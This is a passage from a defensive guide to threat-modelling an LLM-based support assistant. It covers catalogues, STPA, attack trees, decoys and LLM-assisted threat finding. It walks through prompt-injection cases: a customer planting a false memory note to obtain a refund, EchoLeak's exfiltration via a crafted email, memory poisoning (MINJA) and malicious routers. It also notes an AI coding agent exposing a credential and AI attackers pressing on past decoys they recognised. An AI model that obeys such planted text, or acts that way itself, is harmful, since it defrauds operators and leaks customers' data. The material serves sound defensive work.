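The team applies PHANTOM-B's headings to one component from its map before consulting a longer catalogue. The support assistant's saved notes are a good candidate because they carry text from customers' emails into later prompts, and no code limits what they contain. The following table is an invented example of what the team might produce.

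| PHANTOM-B heading | Threat to the saved notes |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A customer's email makes the assistant note that staff have confirmed that parcels to her address go missing |
| Hallucination | The model records a promise of a refund that nobody made |
| Anthropomorphization | An engineer tells the model not to save card numbers and assumes that it will comply as a colleague would |
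| Non-explainability | A note leads to a refund, and nobody can find out which email produced the note |
| Training issues | Nothing specific to the notes |
| Over-reliance | A tenant's staff treat a note as a verified record of what the customer was told |
| Missing security engineering | The store files notes by the customer's email address alone, so a person who shops with two tenants carries notes from one to the other |
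| Biases | The model describes customers who write poor English as difficult, and later replies treat them worse |

The threat under non-explainability could lead to an incident the operator cannot reconstruct, which the operator has already listed as an unacceptable loss. The map alone had not shown how this could happen. The operator deletes its logs after 30 days, but nothing deletes the notes. Suppose the customer in the top row plants her note on 1 March. On 10 April she orders a coat, says it never arrived, and gets a refund because of the note. By then, the logs no longer contain the email that would explain the refund.

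Next, the team goes through OWASP's categories and, for each one, writes down a threat or the reason it doesn't apply. Two categories from the list for LLM applications add threats here. Hidden context exposure covers anything in the prompt that the user isn't meant to see. The notes are in the prompt, so a customer might get the assistant to read them back, including the remark that she is difficult. Unbounded consumption covers excessive use of the model. A customer could get the assistant to save hundreds of notes about her, and the operator would pay for the model to read them every time she wrote. PHANTOM-B has no heading for cost or denial of service, so a team following Shostack's scheme would have to find that threat with STRIDE.

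The OWASP list can also help the team refine a threat it has already found. Invicti says the 2026 entry on prompt injection now covers persistent memory, where an injected instruction can affect every later session that reads it. The planted note is an example, so testing it takes at least two conversations, although the team might have planned to use a single email.

The team should use ATLAS last, and only for the threats it ranks highest. The new OWASP edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so the team doesn't need to read the whole matrix. For the planted note, the team would look up techniques for corrupting an agent's memory, read the case studies and record each technique's maturity level. A level of "realized" is a better basis for a likelihood score than a guess, but a level of "feasible" is little reassurance when anyone can try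 the technique by sending an email.

Research papers can fill gaps in the catalogues. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA that plants false entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures only whether the entries get into memory, and an attacker would still need the agent to act on them.

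The team should describe each threat in its own words and add the catalogue label with the year of the edition, because a label's meaning can change between editions. "LLM07" meant insecure plugin design in an early OWASP list, system prompt leakage in 2025 and misinformation in 2026, so a ticket that says only "LLM07: fixed" could refer to any of the three.

### What a comparison of three methods found

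There is little evidence on whether AI-specific lists help teams find more threats. The most direct study is by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who applied three AI-aware methods to a small company's market-report service. To choose the methods, they searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight that described suitable methods, and picked three from 2024 that dealt with generative AI.

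The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE-based threats for data, models, environments and processes. ADMIn is organised around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts and pretrained models to the data-flow diagram, and its software suggests possible threats from sources including ATLAS and the AI Exchange, another OWASP resource.

The researchers applied the methods themselves. The service has 10 processes and 27 data flows, and they concentrated on four processes that use a language model and the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked which categories in OWASP's 2025 list matched the threats each method identified. Weaknesses in vector search, which many services use to retrieve documents, did not apply, so nine categories remained.

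| OWASP category (2025 name) | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | OWASP rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No | 3 |
| Supply chain | No | No | No | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
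| Misinformation | No | No | No | 7 |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No | 8, as hidden context exposure |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No | 10 |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. All of them missed the same five, so using all of them would have covered no more categories than using ADMIn alone. The missed categories include excessive agency and supply chain, which OWASP now ranks third and fourth.

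The support assistant's operator could have missed the same things. Its worst threats include tampering by the router, a supply-chain risk. The assistant's power to pay refunds without approval is an example of excessive agency. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that the methods did best on threats that enter through the model's inputs. None of the methods had symbols or lists for supply-chain elements such as third-party machine-learning libraries. A team can make up for this by drawing every supplier on the diagram.

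Surprisingly, the AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection in a service that reads strangers' emails. This may be partly because of how the attacks were labelled. The framework includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour, and a more generous reader might have counted those as prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a category only when the match was clear, and they acknowledge that their interpretation may have influenced the results.

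Counting categories can also overstate how well a method works, because one threat is enough to cover a whole category. For the support assistant, a team could tick off sensitive information disclosure after noticing that the model might reveal a customer's address, but never think of the cache that gives one tenant's answers to another tenant's customers. The study had no independent list of the service's real weaknesses, so it could not measure how many threats each method missed within a category or how many of the threats it identified were false alarms.

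Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on seven dimensions, including how well they identified important threats and how much effort they would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every dimension. All the methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system. ADMIn did worse than the others on several dimensions, perhaps because much of it concerns attacks on models and this company rents its models from a provider. An operator that also rents its models should expect to skip large parts of any catalogue that covers training.

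The developers found the results on prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable. One said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system.

The ratings are weak evidence about how the methods work in practice, because none of the seven developers had applied them. They read a report that described each method, the threats it had produced and its coverage of OWASP's categories. Their scores for effort are guesses, and ThreatFinderAI's high marks may partly reflect how good it looked in the report. The study also involved only one company and one system. In a stronger test, several teams, including one with no special method, would analyze the same system and compare the threats they found.

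### Older evidence on STRIDE and diagrams

A 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen found that STRIDE was slow and that its users tended to miss threats. The study measured how people performed with STRIDE but didn't compare it with another method, so it can't show whether the same analysts would have done better with something else. It is also too old to cover products built on language models.

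Missed threats are a more worrying result than slow analysis, because a manager can see from timesheets that an analysis took too long but has no record of a threat that nobody wrote down. Adding an AI-specific catalogue to STRIDE gives analysts more to look for, but it also adds work to a method that was already slow. This is another reason to start with eight prompts and save ATLAS for the highest-ranked threats.

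A second person can check the analysis for gaps. Mbaka and colleagues found in 2025 that written descriptions sometimes help with this more than diagrams do, so a reviewer of the saved notes should get the full sentence about the customer and her missing parcels, along with a paragraph on how notes enter later prompts. The reviewer would learn very little from an arrow labelled "LLM01". The team still needs a diagram to find the threats in the first place.

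### Why one label can need several defences

A team that correctly labels a threat may still not know from the label where to put the defence. Chu reviewed 116 papers on AI agent security and sorted them by which of seven layers of the system was under attack: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside packages, and governance.

Chu describes two real incidents that share an old OWASP label, insecure plugin design. In one, a tool that connected AI agents to the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file led GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to run an attacker's code. Chu recommends verifying a package before connecting it to defend against the Postmark attack, and isolating what tools return to defend against the Copilot attack. A team that used only one of these defences against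 "insecure plugin design" could have remained open to the other attack.

Chu's broader argument is weaker than these cases. The survey treats two layers as separate only if they need different defences, so attacks on different layers need different defences by definition. One person did all the sorting, and the comparison with OWASP's and MITRE's labels covers only five attacks.

A short proof also shows that a defence that reads only one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, because an attack that changes nothing the defence reads makes an alarm no more likely. Most of that conclusion is already in the proof's assumptions, but it is easy to make the mistake of relying on such a defence to catch attacks on other layers.

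Suppose the operator of the support assistant tries to stop prompt injection with a filter that looks for instructions in incoming emails. The filter might catch an email that tells the assistant to pay a refund immediately. It could easily miss a customer's false claim in March that staff have confirmed a problem with deliveries to her address. When she writes in April about a missing coat, her email contains only an ordinary complaint, and the false note comes from the operator's own store, which the filter doesn't check. Chu points out that in such attacks no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the use of the false information.

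The order-date check from the refund example wouldn't help either, because the coat is a recent order. A defence against the planted note has to act on the notes. The operator could record which email each note came from, delete notes after a set time, and stop the prompt builder from presenting a customer's claim as a staff decision. The threat model should therefore name the component where each defence acts, as well as the catalogue label.

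Researchers have studied slow attacks like this one less. Chu also sorted the papers by how long an attack takes to cause harm after the attacker plants it, which gave 28 combinations of layer and timing. Seven had no published defence, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that carry over between sessions or lie dormant. The search left out most conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, so practitioners may know more than the survey covers. But a team looking for a ready-made test of its saved notes may not find one.

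### Why coverage cannot reveal what a catalogue lacks

A threat model's coverage is the share of a catalogue's relevant entries for which the team has found a threat. High coverage can overstate how many of a system's weaknesses the team has found, because the catalogue may not include them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the support assistant has 50 real weaknesses and a catalogue has one entry for each of 30 of them. If the team finds 27 of those 30 and nothing else, its coverage is 90%, but it has found only 54% of the weaknesses. The team can't calculate the 54%, because nobody has a list of all 50.

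Changes in coverage can also be misleading. If the catalogue's editors add ten more of the service's weaknesses, the team's score drops from 90% to 68%, even though neither the service nor the threat model has changed. The score stays at 90% if the team keeps using the old edition.

The study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues has the same limitation. They scored the methods against OWASP's list, so a method that found a serious threat outside the ten categories would have earned no credit for it. ThreatFinderAI also draws on OWASP's AI Exchange, so it is not fully independent of the standard used to judge it. The study can show that the methods missed supply-chain risks, because OWASP lists them, but it can't show which risks both the methods and OWASP missed.

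An attack catalogue that looks complete can soon be out of date, as the growth of ATLAS shows. MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November, and Expel gives 101 for August 2026. A team that had covered every technique in September 2025 and did no further work would have covered at most about 65% of the August 2026 list. Some additions are probably old attacks that MITRE had not yet written up or had grouped differently.

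Other techniques were discovered when new systems failed. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight. As the title indicates, the incidents revealed techniques that ATLAS had not listed. Until then, an organisation running such an agent could have covered every technique in ATLAS and still been vulnerable to the new ones.

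OWASP's use of real incidents only partly solves the problem. Sorting thousands of incidents into ten existing categories can show that misinformation should rank higher, but it is much less likely to show that the list needs an eleventh category. The 2026 edition widened several categories but kept the same ten. Public vulnerability databases also contain only what someone noticed and reported.

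For this reason, a team should keep threats in its spreadsheet even if they match no catalogue entry. The support assistant keeps its logs for 30 days but its notes permanently, and this gap doesn't clearly belong to any of OWASP's ten categories for LLM applications. Finding it would not raise the team's coverage score, but fixing it could allow the operator to explain a wrongful refund.

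## Finding risks that no catalogue lists

An unlisted risk is one that appears in neither the team's threat model nor the catalogues the team uses. Risks go unlisted for different reasons, so a search that finds one may miss another.

### Three kinds of unknown risk

Some risks are well known elsewhere but new to the team. Engineers who run large websites know that a shared cache can serve one customer's page to another, but a team that has only built software for single customers may not. Reading incident reports and catalogues, or spending an hour with someone who has run a similar service, is an easier way to find these risks than holding a long internal workshop.

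Other risks arise when familiar parts combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The planted note about missing parcels is an example, because the team already knew that customers sometimes lie and that the assistant saves notes. To find such risks, the team has to trace how the parts affect one another, which a list of parts doesn't show.

A few risks are new to everyone. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that listens and speaks, describes rare cases in testing where the model began answering in an imitation of the user's voice. A team working from a diagram would probably have thought of a user asking the model to impersonate someone, but is much less likely to have thought of the model doing so unasked. Risks like this usually appear when people use the system, so the team needs to try it out, read its records and set traps.

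A team can't know in advance which kind of risk it is missing, so it should read, reason about the design and watch the real service, even if that leaves less time for each.

### Reversing the design's assumptions

Every design depends on assumptions that nobody checks any more because they seem obvious. In assumption reversal, the team writes these assumptions down, supposes that each is false and works out what would follow. It then checks the code, contracts or records to see whether each one is true. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a related method for the US Army in the 1990s. They concentrated on assumptions that a plan depends on heavily and that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime.

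A good way to collect assumptions is to point to each arrow on the map and ask why it is safe. For the support assistant's refund action, the answers might include these:

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| One refund request leads to one payment | The payment company's reply arrives late, the tool service sends the request again, and the customer receives $360 for a $180 coat |
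| The limit of 200 is in dollars | A tenant that sells in Kuwaiti dinars can lose about $650 on each refund |
| One order leads to at most one refund | The model splits a $600 order into three refunds of $200, and each one passes the check |
| The order record shows earlier refunds | A tenant's employee refunds the coat by hand on the payment company's website, and the assistant refunds it again |
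| Tenants notice wrong refunds quickly | A tenant that reads only quarterly totals complains after the operator has deleted the logs |

Only the third row involves a decision by the model, and none requires an attacker. A team that had spent the week thinking about prompt injection could easily have missed the other four. Most of them are also quick to check. For example, an engineer can find out in a few minutes whether the code compares currencies before it compares amounts.

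Two people could probably do this for one action in half a day. The evidence that it works comes mainly from planners' accounts of using it, which can't show what the same people would have found by another method. It can also miss the most dangerous assumption if nobody recognises it as an assumption. Someone who didn't build the refund function should therefore ask the questions, because the builder would probably take it for granted that the amount is in dollars.

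### Working backwards with attack trees

Unlike assumption reversal, which starts from the design, an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. The goal goes at the top and the ways of reaching it go underneath, each divided into smaller steps. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them, while others are all required.

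If the team estimates what each step would cost the attacker, it can work out the cheapest attack. A set of joint requirements costs the sum of its steps, and a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one. Suppose a competitor wants a tenant's wholesale price list, with invented costs:

| Alternative route | Steps, all of them necessary | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Open an account as a tenant ($100); write emails until one defeats the filter ($400) | $500 |
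| Logs | Buy an engineer's stolen password ($1,000); get past the second login check ($4,000) | $5,000 |
| A person | Persuade one of the tenant's wholesale customers to share a copy ($50) | $50 |

The whole tree costs $50. Repairing the document search would not protect the price list from this competitor, who would ask a wholesaler for it instead. The repair would still protect documents that no customer has, such as a tenant's complaints file, so the operator needs a separate tree for those.

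A tree takes an hour or two to build and is easy to show to a manager. But it omits any route that nobody thought of, so it can make the attack look more expensive than it is. Attack trees also need an attacker with a goal, so they are awkward for faults like the double refund.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, covers accidents as well as attacks. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, where an accident can happen even when no component has broken. She starts from the premise that a controller gives commands to a process based on the information it has about that process. If that information is wrong or out of date, a normally safe command can cause harm.

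Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The first is to name the losses and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. The operator's list of unacceptable losses already includes $5,000 a day in refunds that no tenant owed. One hazard is that the assistant refunds an order that has already been settled another way.

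In the second step, the team diagrams who controls what and what information comes back. The tenant's administrator controls the refund policy. The model decides on a refund, the tool service checks the amount, and the payment company moves the money. The order record and the payment company's reply come back to the model as text in a prompt, and that text is the model's only source of information about the order.

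The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. The handbook gives four ways, and the team tries all of them on the refund:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
| Leaving it out causes harm | The assistant tells a customer that it has paid her refund but never requests the payment |
| Giving it causes harm | The assistant refunds an order outside the tenant's return period |
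| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant refunds a coat after the customer's bank has already returned the money |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A tenant recalls a faulty kettle, and the assistant keeps refunding kettles after the recall has ended |

In the fourth step, the team explains how each unsafe command could happen. The late refund, for example, could start with a customer who is tired of waiting and asks her bank to reverse the card payment. The bank returns her $180, and the payment company records a dispute, but the tenant's shop doesn't copy disputes into its order records. Two days later, the assistant reaches her original email, reads the order record, sees a valid return and pays her another $180.

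The model decided correctly on the information it had, and nobody lied to it, so better training or a better injection filter would make no difference. The defence is to have the tool service check with the payment company for open disputes before each refund. Some payment companies may already block refunds on disputed payments, so the team should check this before writing any code. Some customers may also start to use the gap deliberately once they learn of it.

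STPA is useful because it makes the team consider omissions and timing. People who ask only "what can go wrong with a refund?" tend to think of refunds that should never have happened, and are less likely to think of a refund that was correct on Monday but wrong by Wednesday.

STPA is slower than assumption reversal. A small team might need a day to analyze one action and a few weeks to analyze the whole support assistant. Leveson and Thomas say that when others compared STPA with older methods on real systems, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the right answer is already known. However, the method's developers reported these comparisons, the systems were industrial, and STPA may have found more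 causes partly because the analysts spent longer on it.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a real vulnerability that combined familiar parts in an unforeseen way. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, disclosed it in June 2025. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, documents and chats.

An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email. She did not need to open it or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Text in the email then led Copilot to put confidential information into a web address in its answer. Her browser automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer, sending the information to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no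 customers.

The attack got past several defences. A filter for injected instructions did not catch the email, which was worded as though addressed to a person. Other code removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. The browser would contact only approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service could pass a request on to an outside address. The attack depended on a design decision to put a stranger's email and the company's private documents in the same prompt.

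Few of the parts were new. Researchers had shown in 2023 that injected text could make a chat assistant leak data through an image URL. A team with a catalogue could have listed prompt injection and data disclosure, named a filter for each, and considered both risks handled.

Assumption reversal could also have missed EchoLeak if the team had reversed one assumption at a time. If only the injection filter fails, the link remover still keeps the data inside. If only the link remover fails, the browser's list of approved addresses still holds. The design looks safe each time because the other defences still work. Four assumptions give 11 combinations of two or more, which is manageable for one loss but soon becomes impractical for a whole system.

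An attack tree with "private data reaches an outsider's server" at the top would have shown all the necessary steps together, but it could also have led the team to underestimate the likelihood of a successful attack. If each of four defences stops 90% of attempts, an attacker with his own copy of the product can work on them separately and beat each in about ten attempts, or 40 in all. He can then combine the four successes into an attack that works nearly every time. Multiplying the four 10% success rates gives a chance of one in 10,000, but that figure holds only for an attacker who has to beat all four defences at once by luck.

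STPA would probably have pointed most directly to a remedy. The unsafe command is the browser contacting an address that the model has written. Asking when that would be harmful leads to a simple rule that the browser should not contact any such address until a person chooses to. The rule works whatever the email said. But it is easy to favour STPA now that the answer is public, and a fair comparison would give the old design to analysts who had never heard of EchoLeak. The people who found the flaw did so by attacking the working product.

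The support assistant could have a similar flaw in a part of the system that the team has not diagrammed. Suppose tenants' staff read conversations on a web page that the operator provides. If that page loads images from addresses in the model's text, a customer's email could cause one tenant's data to be sent to an outsider as soon as an employee opens the conversation.

### Writing lists separately before discussion

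Teams often look for threats in group discussions, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) asked Yale students questions such as what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb. After removing duplicates, they found that four people working alone produced nearly twice as many ideas as four people talking together. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) traced most of the loss to people forgetting or dropping ideas while they waited for others to finish speaking.

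These experiments counted ideas and sometimes rated their quality. They had no list of true answers, so they can't show that a team that writes first will find more of a system's real weaknesses, though it will probably have more candidates to check. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) found that people working alone produced more ideas than groups that talked, but the ideas they picked as best were no better than the groups' picks, and neither picked much better than chance. A team should therefore put every distinct threat through its normal ranking rather than vote for favourites at the end of the meeting.

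For the support assistant, five people could each take the map and one unacceptable loss and silently list threats for fifteen minutes. Someone then merges the lists and reads them out without names, so that a junior engineer's threat gets the same consideration as the security chief's. Including discussion, this takes about five person-hours. The overlap is also worth recording, because if nearly every threat appears on only one list, the group has probably missed others.

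### Imagining that the failure has already happened

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team that the project has failed, and everyone writes down the reasons. The operator might say, "It is next March, and our largest tenant has left because of something the assistant did. What happened?"

In a 1989 study, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain various events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for certain events, and more of the reasons described specific actions. Setting the event in the past made little difference by itself. Klein later wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%, a figure that many guides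 to premortems repeat. The figure comes from the 1989 study, which did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

A later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured a different outcome, how confident people were in a university's plan for a flu epidemic after reviewing it. A premortem lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's pros and cons or simply criticising it did. Lower confidence helps if a team is too sure of itself, but it doesn't mean the team has found the plan's real faults.

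Even so, a premortem takes half an hour and gives people permission to criticise a project that their manager likes. The evidence suggests describing the failure as certain, so "the tenant has left" should draw more detailed stories than "the tenant might leave". One such story might be that the assistant told hundreds of customers about a sale that had ended, the tenant honoured the prices to avoid bad publicity, and nobody at the operator knew until the invoice arrived.

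### Letting people from different fields try a prototype

In open-ended probing, people use a working prototype without a script and write down anything that surprises them. The team first sets up test accounts, invented orders and a payment system that moves no real money. It then chooses people for what they know outside software. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, law and international security to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

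The support assistant's operator could invite an accountant, a fraud investigator from a shop, a former call-centre worker and a translator. The accountant might ask how the assistant refunds an order paid for partly with a gift voucher. If it refunds the full amount to the customer's card, someone with a stack of stolen vouchers could turn them into cash. The translator might find that the assistant is stricter about return periods in Polish than in English.

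A test that scores each reply as safe or unsafe is poorly suited to making either discovery, so the instructions should ask the visitors to report surprising behaviour as well as rule-breaking. Someone from the team should sit with them, because an outsider often doesn't know which behaviour is surprising. The translator, for example, might think the voucher refund was good service.

This search takes more work than any so far. Using four people for a day and an engineer to prepare the prototype would require perhaps six or seven person-days. The case for variety is plausible and has some striking examples, including the imitated voice. But without a comparison to an equally large group from one field, nobody can say how much of the benefit comes from the mix of fields rather than from having more people try the system.

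### Reading logs and support tickets for surprises

Once the service is running, customers do things that no tester tried. Someone on the team should regularly read a sample of real conversations, together with any complaints. It helps to read the incoming email first, write down what the assistant should do, and only then look at what it did, because a reader who skips this step can find almost any fluent answer reasonable.

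Random samples reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. Suppose a fault affects one in 1,000 of the support assistant's 20,000 daily messages, which is 20 customers a day. A person who reads 100 random messages a week has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in any one week. The team should therefore also read unusual conversations, such as the longest ones, those with the most tool requests, and those in which the customer asks how the assistant knew something.

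Those filters find only the kinds of strangeness that the team anticipated. Anthropic's system Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, partly avoids this limit. A model summarises each conversation, and a program groups similar summaries and names each group. Analysts then browse the groups without deciding in advance what to look for. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so the abuse was visible only in the pattern across conversations.

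Reading logs takes time and exposes customers' private messages to another person. Reviewers can find harm this way only after it has begun, and a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal may leave no complaint. The operator deletes its logs after 30 days, so a quarterly review would miss most of the quarter.

### Planting decoys

A decoy is something that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a password to an empty account. If someone uses it, the team knows that an outsider has seen the place where it was stored. The team has to guess what a thief would want but not how the thief would get in, so decoys are one of the few methods that can reveal a break-in by a route nobody has imagined.

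HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, used decoys to find out what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that his team seeded about two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. The test ran from July to November 2026. Each prompt carried unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, so the use of a secret pointed to a particular route (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, citing Ars Technica).

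The most serious findings were breaches at three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, Constantin reports, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred decoy AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, and the decoys were eventually used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model. UA.News says Moore concluded from this that the attackers were copying data where requests enter the host's systems.

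Moore also found misuse that needed no break-in. Some marketplaces send each request to the cheapest reseller, who can keep the prompts by switching on logging. UA.News reports that Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to use of the secrets. The people he traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net.

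Moore also found that systems at a Chinese AI company opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts with a privacy setting, either "no data collection" or zero data retention, which is meant to stop a provider from storing prompts after processing them. Moore later named the company as MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The visits occurred only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

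### How the companies replied, and what the decoys prove

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, replied on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. The company removed three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the entry points that providers offer for particular models) and told all potentially affected customers. It is also adapting Moore's method to run such tests continuously.

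MiniMax said that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had since stopped doing this and deleted the stored links, and that it found no evidence in the requests it examined that conversations had reached third parties. This explains automatic visits quite well, but it less obviously explains a link that, according to The Standard, appeared weeks later in a workplace chat and was then opened on devices in Beijing and Shanghai. A security analyst could have pasted it there.

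ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the causes that three other companies gave. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which let someone download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that processed requests from OpenRouter. Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service for more than five months. ENTER.CO also says that OpenRouter removed these three providers, but OpenRouter links to their notices without saying which providers it removed.

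The strength of the evidence depends on the decoy. A visit to a decoy link shows that some system had the text, but that system may have been an automatic scanner. An attempt to log in with a decoy key is much harder to explain innocently. A lack of alarms doesn't prove that a provider is safe, because a thief who reads prompts for business secrets and ignores the decoys would not set one off.

Timing also matters because the largest theft took place in short periods. A one-off test in September would have found nothing. Suppose the support assistant's host suffers a theft that lasts two hours. If the operator sends one decoy a day at a random time, the decoy has about an 8% chance of being stolen. If the operator sends one every fifteen minutes, about eight will fall within the two hours. This adds 96 prompts a day to the 20,000 real messages.

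Decoy keys should not let a thief do anything. On the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a security researcher describes a decoy cloud account with a rule that refuses every action. Thieves came in three waves, AWS refused 25 of their requests, and the owner lost nothing. The only work the researcher counts is writing the rule, but someone also has to watch for the alarm.

Automated attackers may be even easier to catch. Another post on ai.rud.is (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI attackers went ahead in about 73% of the cases where they had flagged something as suspicious. One model identified a password file as an obvious trap but carried on with the attack. This weakness may not last, because developers can train models to avoid it.

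For the support assistant, the safest place for decoys is an invented tenant with invented customers. Its prompts would pass through the same router and host as real tenants' prompts, but no real customer would see the decoys. The team could put a decoy AWS key in one email and a unique email address in an order record. Spam to that address would mean someone had copied the record.

A decoy key would not reveal a router that changes the model's output. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* reports an earlier test of 428 routers, in which 17 used the researchers' AWS keys and nine inserted malicious tool requests. To check for tampering, the operator could send emails that each have only one correct tool request, then compare the output with that request. Xcitium warns that a router can hide its attack until certain conditions are met, so these emails should look like normal traffic. For example,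 a test refund for a $20 mug would not detect a router that tampers only with refunds over $150.

### Using language models to propose threats

A language model can produce fifty threats in a minute, and several research groups have built tools that give it a system's description and reference material. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) does this for privacy, using two collections of known threats. One covers LINDDUN, an established scheme with seven categories of privacy threat. The other covers attacks on trained models, such as working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

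For each data flow, the tool retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the two collections and adds them to a description of the flow. A language model then lists threats, with a reason and a source for each. For a flow in a face-recognition system, the model proposed that an attacker might intercept unencrypted data or reconstruct facial traits from stored measurements.

Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face-recognition system with seven data flows and a self-driving system with fourteen. No expert list of the true threats existed, so they measured agreement. PriMod4AI reproduced 77.5% to 85.2% of the threat categories that PILLAR, an older tool that also uses a language model, had found for each flow. They also ran PriMod4AI with two models, which agreed on whether a threat was present in 78% of cases for the face-recognition system and 71.5% for the self-driving system.

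Those figures probably overstate the tool's performance. To compare the models, Savaliya and colleagues treated two threats as the same if their names shared more than a fifth of their combined words. That rule counts "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" as one threat because they share two of four words, but the first reconstructs private data from a model and the second copies the model.

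The statistics are also hard to reconcile. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement *Pₒ* for the agreement *Pₑ* that chance would produce:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

For the face-recognition system, the paper reports *Pₒ* = 0.78 and κ = 0.75, which together imply a *Pₑ* of about 0.14. But if two raters answer yes or no and agree on 78% of their pooled answers, *Pₑ* must be at least 0.48, so κ can't exceed about 0.58. The published κ may be an average over separate data flows. Even perfect agreement would not show that the threats were real, since two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake or miss the same threat.

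ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov proposed in 2025, is closer to what the support assistant's operator needs because it is designed for applications that contain language models. It would draw on a company's existing threat models and architecture records and update the threat model as the system changes. Its published evidence is even thinner, since the proposal includes only an early trial with ChatGPT on one simple application and leaves the proper evaluation with practitioners for later.

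These tools seem best suited to risks that are already known elsewhere. A model is trained on far more incident reports than any engineer has read, and a retrieval system supplies it with the relevant ones. Because the tools rely on published threats, it is doubtful that they can find risks that are new to everyone. They may help with combinations if the team describes the system in enough detail. For example, a model given only the fact that the assistant "issues refunds" can't discover that the shop fails to record bank disputes.

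The model's speed also shifts work to the engineers who check its proposals. At ten minutes each, fifty proposals take one engineer more than eight hours to check. People should write their own lists before they see the model's, or they may spend the meeting editing its ideas.

An operator can test such a tool on a past incident by giving the model a description of the service as it was beforehand, asking for threats and checking whether the incident is among them. An incident that was never made public is a better test than EchoLeak, because a recent model's training data probably includes reports of EchoLeak.

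## Following new attacks and revising the threat model

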